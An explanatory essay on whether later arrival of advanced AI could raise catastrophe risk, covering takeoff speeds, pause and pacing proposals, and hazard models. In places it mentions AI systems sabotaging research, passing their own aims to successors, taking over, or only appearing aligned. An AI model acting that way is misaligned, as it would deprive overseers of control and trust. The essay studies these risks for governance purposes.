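# Arguments that longer AI timelines could raise catastrophe risk

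## The claim and where it came from

AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, including AI research. Much of the literature uses the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for roughly the same thing. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The frontier is the most capable AI systems at any given time and the developers who build them.

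The claim is that advanced AI could be more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives later, because the conditions under which it arrives may worsen in the meantime. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people who worry about such a catastrophe presume that a later arrival would be safer, because it leaves more time to prepare. Someone who makes the claim can accept that preparation helps and still argue that worsening conditions could outweigh that benefit.

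### Timelines and takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that the classic definition, the time from AGI to superintelligence, comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. She finds both the start and the end of that interval hard to define, so she looks at physical technology instead. Her measure applies once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months through software alone, and technologies that would have taken people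 centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same feedback loop exists, but it also requires automating the physical side of AI production, which takes longer. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom, who starts at human-level AI. Davidson starts at AI that is still below human level but already hugely impactful, and stops at human level, because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about that period. By his definition, a takeoff may already be under way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) now do much of the troubleshooting for its researchers (Fortune, 2026). People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four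 to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

A timeline gives the date when takeoff starts, and takeoff speed determines how long it lasts. In principle, a short or long timeline can go with a fast or slow takeoff.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | Little time before human-level AI, then years in which people can study each stronger generation and respond to it | Little time before human-level AI and very little after it |
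| **Long timelines** | Many years to prepare, then several more while AI improves | Many years to prepare with weaker systems, then a sudden climb |

Long timelines with a slow takeoff provide far more months than any other combination. But that combination may be hard to get, and a slow takeoff brings its own problems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a slow takeoff to attract much more high-quality safety work. They also thought it more likely to end with many actors holding comparable systems, since competitors would have time to catch up. They thought it unclear whether this would be good or bad overall.

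### The 2023 debate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this same grid in the company's statement, writing that many at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post from later in 2023, takes this passage as its starting point. Altman gave three reasons. Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination". They also seemed more likely to produce a slow takeoff, because less hardware overhang (computing power that developers are not yet using for the most capable AI but could suddenly switch to it) would have built up. And a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Altman also expected that developers would need to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures", so the plan amounts to moving faster early on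 so that developers can slow down later.

Some readers were skeptical of OpenAI's conclusion that building AI soon was safest, because the company makes its money by building AI. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* opens by imagining a beautifully worded ExxonMobil statement on climate change, which promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's argument could still be sound even if it serves the company's interests.

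Two people outside OpenAI wrote the forum post to test the claim, and they had to guess at much of Altman's reasoning. They found the resulting case stronger than they had expected, but neither fully accepted it. They add "continuous" to "slow" because a takeoff can last for years and still include a jump in capability, which can outpace the safety measures that exist at the time.

Their reconstruction has four steps:

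1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. Governments get time to respond, and developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.
2. Such a takeoff is likelier if AI arrives soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. The path is survivable at all. The writers say they understand this part least, because it mostly depends on how hard alignment is, that is, getting AI systems to do what people intend.

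The argument depends mostly on step 2. The writers concede that long timelines would be better if takeoff were equally slow either way, but they argue that waiting may forfeit the slow takeoff. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about AI risk, and such a group might be able to agree on a slowdown at a dangerous moment. With more time, stronger commercial incentives and lower barriers to entry could bring in more companies, and an agreement that had to include Chinese developers would be harder to reach. Frontier AI also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was building it, which might not last. The writers acknowledge in a footnote that future developers could be more careful than present ones if understanding of AI risk spreads.

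Cotra thinks the correlation probably runs the other way, with longer timelines going with slower takeoffs. The two views can be reconciled, because technical difficulty could make AI arrive late and improve slowly, while a deliberate hold on development could make it arrive late and then improve suddenly.

In step 3, the writers value time during takeoff because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, regulation is usually reactive, and people adapt to AI by living with it. One commenter under the post guessed that a pause gains about six months at the present level of AI and loses about three months at a higher level, since progress catches up afterwards. Let *v* be the value of a month at the higher level, measured in present months. The pause gains 6 and loses 3*v*, so it is worthwhile only if *v* is below 2. Another commenter put *v* at ten for alignment research, which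 means the pause would lose the equivalent of thirty present months to gain six. Neither commenter had measured anything, but if the pause does trade three later months for six present ones, *v* would have to be a fifth of the second commenter's guess for the pause to break even.

A commenter in the same thread objected more bluntly that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and a company can only bring the date forward somewhat. If so, a developer that hurries will get the short timeline but can only hope that takeoff is slow. One of the writers largely accepted this.

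Another 2023 post, *Are short timelines actually bad?*, approached the question from the viewpoint of people who wanted to slow AI development. Its author had seen very little serious discussion of the question, even though many people in the field took the answer for granted, and listed arguments for each side.

The author gave three arguments for speed. First, China might be a bigger player if the boom in language models came ten years later, and the United States would do well to have experimented with powerful systems before then. Second, chips get cheaper, data accumulates and designs improve, so the longer companies wait before spending huge sums, the more abrupt the eventual rise in capabilities could be. Third, the leading companies of the day took safety more seriously than one might have expected, and the public could come to judge other companies by their standard of restraint.

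The arguments against speed begin with research that does not need powerful models. Work on how small networks compute was going well on models that fit on a laptop, and such research takes years because each result builds on earlier ones. Models of the GPT-3 class were already good enough for experiments on deception, so anyone who wants a longer takeoff should want to slow down now, since in the author's view takeoff had already begun. The technical safety community, which was growing by 28 percent a year by one estimate, also needed time to grow.

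The author would have slowed progress at that point but was unsure about a complete five-year stop. The author would probably not have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, and tentatively agreed with Altman about the safest quadrant. These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks that takeoff has started can accept Altman's grid and still conclude that the time to move fast has passed.

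One commenter weighed much the same considerations and came to the opposite preference, for long timelines and a fast takeoff. The commenter thought short timelines raise the risk of accidents, because the technical problem is still unsolved, though they lower the risk of misuse and make takeoff slower. A slow takeoff, in the commenter's view, lowers the risk of accidents by letting developers iterate, but raises the competitive and economic pressure to deploy unsafe models. The commenter saw most of the danger in the unsolved problem, which long timelines help with, and in the pressure to deploy, which a fast takeoff reduces by leaving less time for competition. The commenter agreed with Altman that short timelines make takeoff slower, but disagreed with him about the value of a slow takeoff. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would also bring warning shots (accidents small enough to survive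 and clear enough to alarm people), which would lead to better governance. The commenter agreed that the effect was real but, without much confidence, did not expect it to outweigh the extra time for competition.

According to the same reply, the effect of "shorter" or "longer" timelines depends on the baseline, so the worry about China matters a great deal if the baseline is thirty years and much less if it is ten. This point applies to the whole debate.

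### What "longer" means at the end of 2026

The baseline has moved a long way since then, partly in a single week of November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the pace was holding, according to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning, but forecasters still reacted. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, Lifland,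 Halstead and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a much later median for AGI, 2050, according to a Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). That panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and used a demanding definition of AGI as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost.

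There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical prediction) had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less. Underestimating progress on benchmarks does not prove that forecasters expect AGI too late. Still, a "long" timeline at the end of 2026 may mean AGI in the early 2030s, whereas many readers in 2023 would have taken it to mean the middle of the century. Arguments that rely on effects that take decades are therefore somewhat weaker than they were.

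Even a delay of a few years could add danger in several ways. The longer powerful systems are in use, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. Chips accumulate, as do methods that nobody has yet applied. More actors become able to build dangerous systems, races have more contenders and smaller leads, and the leading developers may care less about safety than today's do. The AI that eventually arrives may have reasoning that is harder for people to read than that of present language models, and it may have many more robots and automated systems to use. The strength of each effect depends on whether AI is late because it is hard to build or because someone held it back. To raise the overall risk, the effects together would have to outweigh the benefits of the extra time to prepare.

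## Late because it is hard, or late because it was held back

Advanced AI could arrive late because the technical problem is harder than it looks, or because chips, electricity, data or money run short. This kind of delay is unforced. Delay is imposed when a company, a government or an international agreement deliberately slows or stops development. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks that the time until AGI first becomes possible depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment, which fierce competition drives, and that any further wait before full deployment is more likely to be deliberate.

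Some dangers of a late arrival grow with time, whether AI is late because it is hard to build or because it was held back. Over fifteen extra years, more actors have time to learn how to build dangerous systems, and there are more robots for an AI to use. A strict agreement might slow these trends somewhat, but it would not reverse them.

Other dangers depend heavily on why AI is late. When AI is late because it is hard, the delay is evidence of slow progress. If developers spend enormous sums and still need until 2045, each step towards human-level AI must have cost a lot, and the steps beyond it may well cost a lot too. Cotra's expectation that long timelines go with slow takeoffs fits this kind of delay. Developers will also have used every chip and method that helped, so little will be left to produce a sudden jump. But AI might be late because a single idea is missing, and whoever found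 it in 2045 could apply it at once to all the chips available then.

If AI is late because somebody held it back, developers may already know how to go further. The delay is then no evidence about how hard the next steps are, and whatever the restriction doesn't cover, such as chip production or research on better methods, can build up until the restriction ends. A switch to a less readable kind of AI is mainly a danger when AI is late because it is hard to build, since developers will look for something else if language models stall. A restriction would push them the same way only if it fell more heavily on language models than on the alternatives.

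### An invented example

This example uses two hypothetical worlds and invented numbers. In the first, advanced AI is easy to build, and developers build it as soon as they can, in 2030, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. In the second, it is harder, so they can't build it until 2045, and the chance is 15 percent. The later arrival is associated with half the risk, even though nobody in either world delays development on purpose.

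Suppose that a government in the easy world sees this comparison and makes everyone wait until 2045. The date now matches the hard world's, but developers in the easy world have known how to build the AI for fifteen years. If safety researchers used that time well, the risk might be 10 percent, which is 20 points lower than it would have been without the wait. If chips piled up and the restriction then collapsed within a week, the risk might be 40 percent, which is 10 points higher. We can't tell from the hard world which of these would happen.

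The hard world's 15 percent is the risk *given* late arrival, while *r* is the risk *if somebody causes* late arrival. The two would be equal if the hard world were safer only because AI arrives later there. That probably isn't the only reason, because whatever made AI hard to build is also likely to affect how fast it improves afterwards. The risk given late arrival also changes once people start imposing delays. If the two worlds are equally likely and people delay AI until 2045 in every easy world, that risk is the average of 15 and *r*, or 27.5 percent when *r* is 40.

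The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. If the hard world has a risk of 45 percent, perhaps because language models failed there and developers turned to a kind of AI that nobody can read, late arrival looks dangerous. But a government that holds back AI in the easy world needn't face this danger, since language models work there. Anyone who cites the dangers of late AI as an argument against a pause has to explain why a pause would bring the same dangers.

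### What a restriction stops and what it leaves running

The value of *r* depends a great deal on the form of the delay.

| Form of delay | What stops | What continues | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Its own frontier training | Everyone else's training, research and chip-buying | A rival catches up |
| One country stops | Frontier training by its companies | Development abroad, and usually chip production and some research at home | A foreign rival gets close, or the government changes its mind |
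| Verified agreement | Whatever the parties ban and can inspect | Whatever the agreement leaves out, and any covert projects | The parties judge it safe to go on, or one of them cheats or leaves |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs above the cap | Research on cheaper methods, chip production, use of existing models | Better methods make the cap irrelevant, or the authorities lift it |
| Limit on using AI for AI research | Research by the newest models | Human research, research by older models, training, sales to customers | Each model becomes old enough to use, or the authorities drop the rule |

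Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive because the company uses some of its lead for precautions, no regulator is needed, and the pause ends on its own. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander discusses a version called the surgical pause. Under this plan, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should wait just under two years. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is, and Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. Few unused chips and methods accumulate during such a pause, since everyone else keeps using what is available.

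A government can hold back all its companies at once. In August 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options that the United States could adopt alone.

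The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but companies could still generate data for later training runs and find ways to run models more cheaply. The group regards this as a stopgap.

Its next option is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would pay for the work and give its competitors the benefits. The group concedes that fixed shares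 add most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability, whereas time is most valuable late in the takeoff.

A cap on the size of training runs has a related weakness, because people can still look for methods that need less computing power. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of an earlier plan expected researchers who can talk freely to find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer machines, where nobody could govern it. Other commenters thought this unlikely. One estimated that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress itself depends on large-scale computing. Another, under the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argued that there have been few radical new designs that work with far less computing power than the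 frontier uses, and wanted a reason to expect more of them during a slowdown. If they are right, a cap also slows the search for ways around it. Neither commenter offers much support, and whether they are right matters more the longer the cap has to last.

The restriction on AI doing AI research, the group's third option, targets takeoff more directly. Companies could use a model for this research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage research or pass their own aims to their successors. The more AI speeds up research, the more the rule would slow it. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. It also seems less likely than a full stop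 to end in a large, sudden jump in capability. If the government dropped the rule, researchers would gain models roughly nine months newer, though they would get them all at once. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some trial and error.

Its last and preferred option limits risk instead of speed. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might allow, for example, no more than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design. But the estimates would depend on judgement, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a firm it disliked.

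All four options face the objection that China would overtake the United States. The group answers that Chinese developers learn much from American models and algorithms, so an American halt would slow them too, and it estimates that they would need about a year to catch up. If they came close, the United States could speed up again. Racing could also shorten the American lead if China can steal what American companies build. This reply makes a short national pause look feasible, but how long the pause could last would depend on China's progress.

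The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Some of its members think starting immediately would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They agree that early pacing adds more time before this milestone than after it. This is close to what worried Altman in 2023, though the project's members want a slowdown.

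### Plan A and the dry tinder

International agreements can last much longer than a year. The best-developed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the scenario, describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The world then spends a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

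Chip production continues throughout the deal, which has drawn the sharpest criticism. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* grants that the extra computing power could help make AI safer, but warns that if the deal broke down, the same chips would power the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent. By 2033, they might allow a year of progress in a couple of weeks. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, links the worry to Tom Davidson.

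The review *Plan A by AI 2040* takes the criticism further. Suppose that the risk of extinction was 10 percent and that, without a deal, shortages of computing power would have prevented a fast intelligence explosion. A deal that lets chips accumulate and then fails could cause one. This is the easy world with *r* above its starting point.

The AI Futures Project accepts in its pacing proposals that international agreements can produce more "dry tinder" than national ones, and says this led it to propose mutually assured compute destruction. Both sides would lose their computing power if the deal collapsed. That threat should make cheating less attractive, and carrying it out would remove most of the hardware problem. But each government would have to give up its chips when it most wanted them, and destroying chips would do nothing about methods. Forethought points out that unapplied software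 improvements also accumulate under the deal.

Others would restrict different inputs. The commenter who feared efficient algorithms wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI knowledge and said that Plan A did nothing to slow the search for such algorithms, but another participant replied that it includes significant attempts to do so. Someone replying on the scenario's behalf added that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Someone else was concerned that if secrecy left only the American and Chinese governments knowing an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

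Another proposal in the same discussion would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue at whatever pace it can. Its proponent guessed that this could add 15 to 30 years in many cases. When the restriction ended, there would be much less hardware available but a larger stock of methods. On the dry-tinder argument alone, this seems better than Plan A, provided that the commenter's 90 percent estimate is roughly right and methods can't advance far without chips.

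### How a pause could backfire

Before any of these plans existed, Nora Belrose made the best-known general case against a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that a pause would damage alignment research, make a fast takeoff more likely and push the work towards less careful people.

She thinks alignment depends on feedback, with researchers testing a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. They are well placed to do this because they can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. A pause would limit them to models about as strong as GPT-4, which she thought were already aligned about as well as they could be. As evidence, she cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to experiment on and produced theories she regards as mostly useless or misleading.

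One commenter replied that the failure of the old theories doesn't show that the newer methods work, since training a chatbot to behave well may only teach it to play a nicer character. The argument is also weaker now because a pause would let researchers study much stronger systems than GPT-4, though not the next generation.

Belrose argues that governments would probably not adopt the pause its advocates would design, but one that covers only some Western countries and leaves out hardware. She expects illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers to work remotely for foreign companies, and governments outside the pause to invest in catching up. Legal laboratories would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models that have too few parameters to fall under the rules but use them more efficiently. As foreign developers caught up, pressure would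 build to lift the pause quickly, and developers would then gain access all at once to the hardware improvements made in the meantime. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage it.

Another contributor to the same debate called this a straw man, saying that nobody was proposing to stop for a while in a few countries and then remove all limits. The actual proposal, they said, was for governments to begin monitoring computing power, negotiate an international regime and use any pause as a stop-gap in the meantime. The contributor agreed that an immediate unilateral halt would probably be ineffective and would favour the least responsible actors. They cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly worked without a world government, as a precedent for an international regime. Belrose answered that a stop-gap might never lead to anything,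 and asked whether the world would then be worse off than with no pause. The same question applies to later proposals for a national pause, which may never become international.

Belrose would oppose even a global pause that worked. In the discussion, she put the chance of tyranny under such a pause at roughly 30 to 40 percent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 percent. She counts permanent tyranny by humans as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and loss of human control. On her estimates, hardly any pause could be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project, in an example for its risk limits, supposes a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed and around 40 percent with good regulation. Someone who accepts those figures can agree with many of Belrose's predictions about politics and still want the pause. Much of the disagreement is about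 how dangerous AI is when nobody slows it down.

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He gives no probabilities, though he calls the dangers "many and quite plausible". Several could arise even without a pause. A campaign could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between states, or it could radicalise some supporters and provoke the industry into sidelining safety researchers. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might dismiss later warnings.

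A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where work would be less open and alignment research perhaps less competent. Signatories to a pause treaty could cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Enforcement could require controls so strong that they push the world towards totalitarianism, and bad regulation could overwhelm real safety work with paperwork. A recession during the pause could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

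Only two items on the list follow fairly directly from AI being late: the world spends longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI (and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced), and hardware and methods may accumulate. Nearly everything else is a side effect of the politics or enforcement of a pause, and would be absent if AI were late because it was hard to build.

Defenders of a slowdown have answers to several of these points. Bostrom fears that a premature pause will look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. The AI Futures Project expects an early slowdown to set a precedent and teach institutions how to manage one, and warns that a government which plans to wait may change its mind or react too late. Both positions are guesses about how politicians and the public will respond. On militarisation, Bostrom accepts that a verified international ban on all new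 frontier systems might avoid the problems that national exemptions cause.

But Bostrom thinks a tight global ban is also the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. That might not bother someone who wants only to avoid extinction or loss of control, but it matters a great deal to Bostrom because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die before AI could extend their lives. Under the forum version of the paper, one commenter objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth but thinks its implications are worth knowing.

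Toby Ord, now at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would accept a ban with no end date. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium somebody has to make a compelling case for resuming it. He agrees that a ban might provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the forbidden level, ready to race when it ended. This last danger arises because a ban that stops the leaders gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

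Ord also thinks a moratorium might become more stable with time. People could get used to it, and investors would have less reason to bet on technology that nobody is allowed to build. Researchers might come to see such work as wrong, as most now do with human cloning. He doesn't think verification is hopeless either. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to saw bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them, and he suggests that rivals could destroy matching numbers of chips in a similar way. If the worry is that computing power will accumulate, he would extend the restrictions to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. That would address the accumulation more directly than a threat to destroy the chips later, but governments would have to restrict an industry that supplies much more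 than AI.

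## More months of exposure to danger

A moratorium like the one Ord favours would stop developers from building stronger AI, but people could keep using existing AI. The danger added by the extra months depends on how likely a catastrophe is in each month.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of danger state risk, which comes from being in a situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, for instance when a developer trains a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to mountaineering, where each day at altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed. A climber who takes twice as long spends more days at altitude but climbs the same stretches.

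Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures both as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability *P* of a catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a *P* of about 11 percent. *P* is a little lower than *H* because the catastrophe can only happen once.

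Suppose takeoff carries a total step hazard of 0.20, however long it takes, and a state hazard of 0.01 a month. Over 18 months, *H* is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, and the probability of catastrophe is 31.6 percent. If the same takeoff lasts 36 months and nobody learns anything more about safety, *H* is 0.56 and the probability is 42.9 percent. These numbers are invented, and the longer takeoff would add much less risk if the state hazard were ten times lower.

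| Length of takeoff | Probability with a state hazard of 0.01 a month | Probability with a state hazard of 0.001 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25.2% | 18.9% |
| 18 months | 31.6% | 19.6% |
| 36 months | 42.9% | 21.0% |

Lengthening the period from 18 to 36 months raises the risk by 11 percentage points in one column and about 1.4 in the other. Shortening it can't bring the risk below 18.1 percent in either column, because the step hazard remains.

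### Slowing down when safety research achieves nothing

Gan's working paper, dated November 2026, follows a developer through takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe in the paper means only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model has four main parts:

- **Capability** (*F*) rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. It rises faster when the developer spends more computing power on capability research, though four times the computing power only doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research, by a factor of ten over the whole takeoff.
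- **Computing power** doubles every six months, whatever the rules. Without restrictions, the developer spends 50 percent of it on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers.
- **Safety knowledge** (*S*) builds up through safety research and protects later models as well as the current one.
- **Hazard** combines state and step hazard and falls as safety knowledge grows.

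Gan writes the monthly hazard as

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × exp(−*S*)

Here *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of operating a model of capability *F*, *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. Gan's Proposition 7 takes the worst case, in which it buys none and *S* stays at zero. A regulator then holds capability research to a constant share of computing power, lower than the developer would have chosen. The proof has three steps:

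1. Every milestone arrives later. In Gan's scenario the limit is 7.7 percent instead of 50, which makes research about 2.5 times slower for the same models and total computing power. An 18-month takeoff then lasts 30 months. (It would last about 46 if computing power didn't keep growing during the extra time.)
2. The developer spends longer at every level of capability. With Gan's numbers, it spends about 2.5 times as long at the lowest levels and about 1.3 times as long at the highest.
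3. The total hazard goes up. Capability still rises from 0 to 1, so the total step hazard is the same as before. The total state hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, and the developer now spends more time at all of them.

This is little more than adding up risk over time, but it shows that a supporter of such a limit has to believe people will learn something in the extra months, unless present and future models carry no state hazard at all. The proposition still holds if safety research achieves very little, but if the research is productive enough, the same slowdown makes takeoff safer.

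This argument also applies only to a constant limit on capability research. A complete pause can have a different effect if computing power keeps growing, because the developer moves faster afterwards. A regulator could also make the developer move computing power from its customers to safety research without reducing capability research. If the safety research achieved nothing, customers would be worse off but the risk wouldn't change.

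Gan quantifies this using the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research has no effect, compute floors (minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research) raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. A rule that makes the developer use older models for its research raises it by 16.8 points, to about 92 percent.

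The older-models rule does more damage because it slows research most after a period of rapid progress, which in this scenario is the end of takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. Compute floors lengthen the early stages most. Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that both rules cause a year of delay, so the 16.8 points figure doesn't measure the effect of the AI Futures Project's nine-month version.

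Gan says that the scenario's inputs are judgments, not estimates, and cites figures much lower than its 75 percent: a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the chance without restrictions were 10 percent and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, compute floors would add less than two percentage points. The scenario also assumes that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed. If more of the danger came from step hazard, both rules would look less harmful.

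The scenario's state hazard is 0.00235 a month at the start of takeoff, so waiting there for a year with no safety learning adds just under a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.60 a month, even with the safety knowledge the developer has gained, and a single month of waiting carries a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Longer timelines mostly add months before takeoff, when AI is weaker than anything in Gan's model, so they should add much less danger per month than a slow finish would. Fifteen years at the starting hazard would still carry about a 34 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody learned anything about safety in that time, but that is hard to believe.

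### How danger changes with speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They first assume that the risk at any given time depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however fast technology advances.

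Stopping for good is the worst choice in this world, because even a small hazard is eventually fatal if it never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can also lead governments to take strong precautions sooner.

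The benefit of speed can be small, though. In one illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Applying this result to AI is also risky, because delaying AI while other work continues is quite different from delaying all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If safety policies and tools improve at their own pace, faster technology can raise the total risk, and in one of their examples it turns a catastrophe that people might have avoided into a certainty. Many people who want slower AI development think the world is in roughly this position, with AI improving faster than the institutions meant to control it.

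In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people who care mainly about the short term can still have reason to slow technology down, because faster progress may bring dangerous technologies forward into their lifetimes even if it lowers total risk over all time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, their term for danger that comes from development itself, which corresponds to step risk. In their model, the monthly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power, here called *z*. If speed doubles, the monthly hazard is 2^*z* times as high but each stage takes half as long, so the total is 2^(*z*−1) times as high. When *z* is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, which is what Gan assumes. When *z* is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29 percent, and when *z* is 1.5, it raises the total by 41 percent. A value above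 1 seems plausible for AI if developers start training the next model before anyone understands the last one.

In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, they consider what happens if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Faster growth then adds transition risk but reduces state risk, so an intermediate speed may be safest. That speed is always above zero if there is any state risk.

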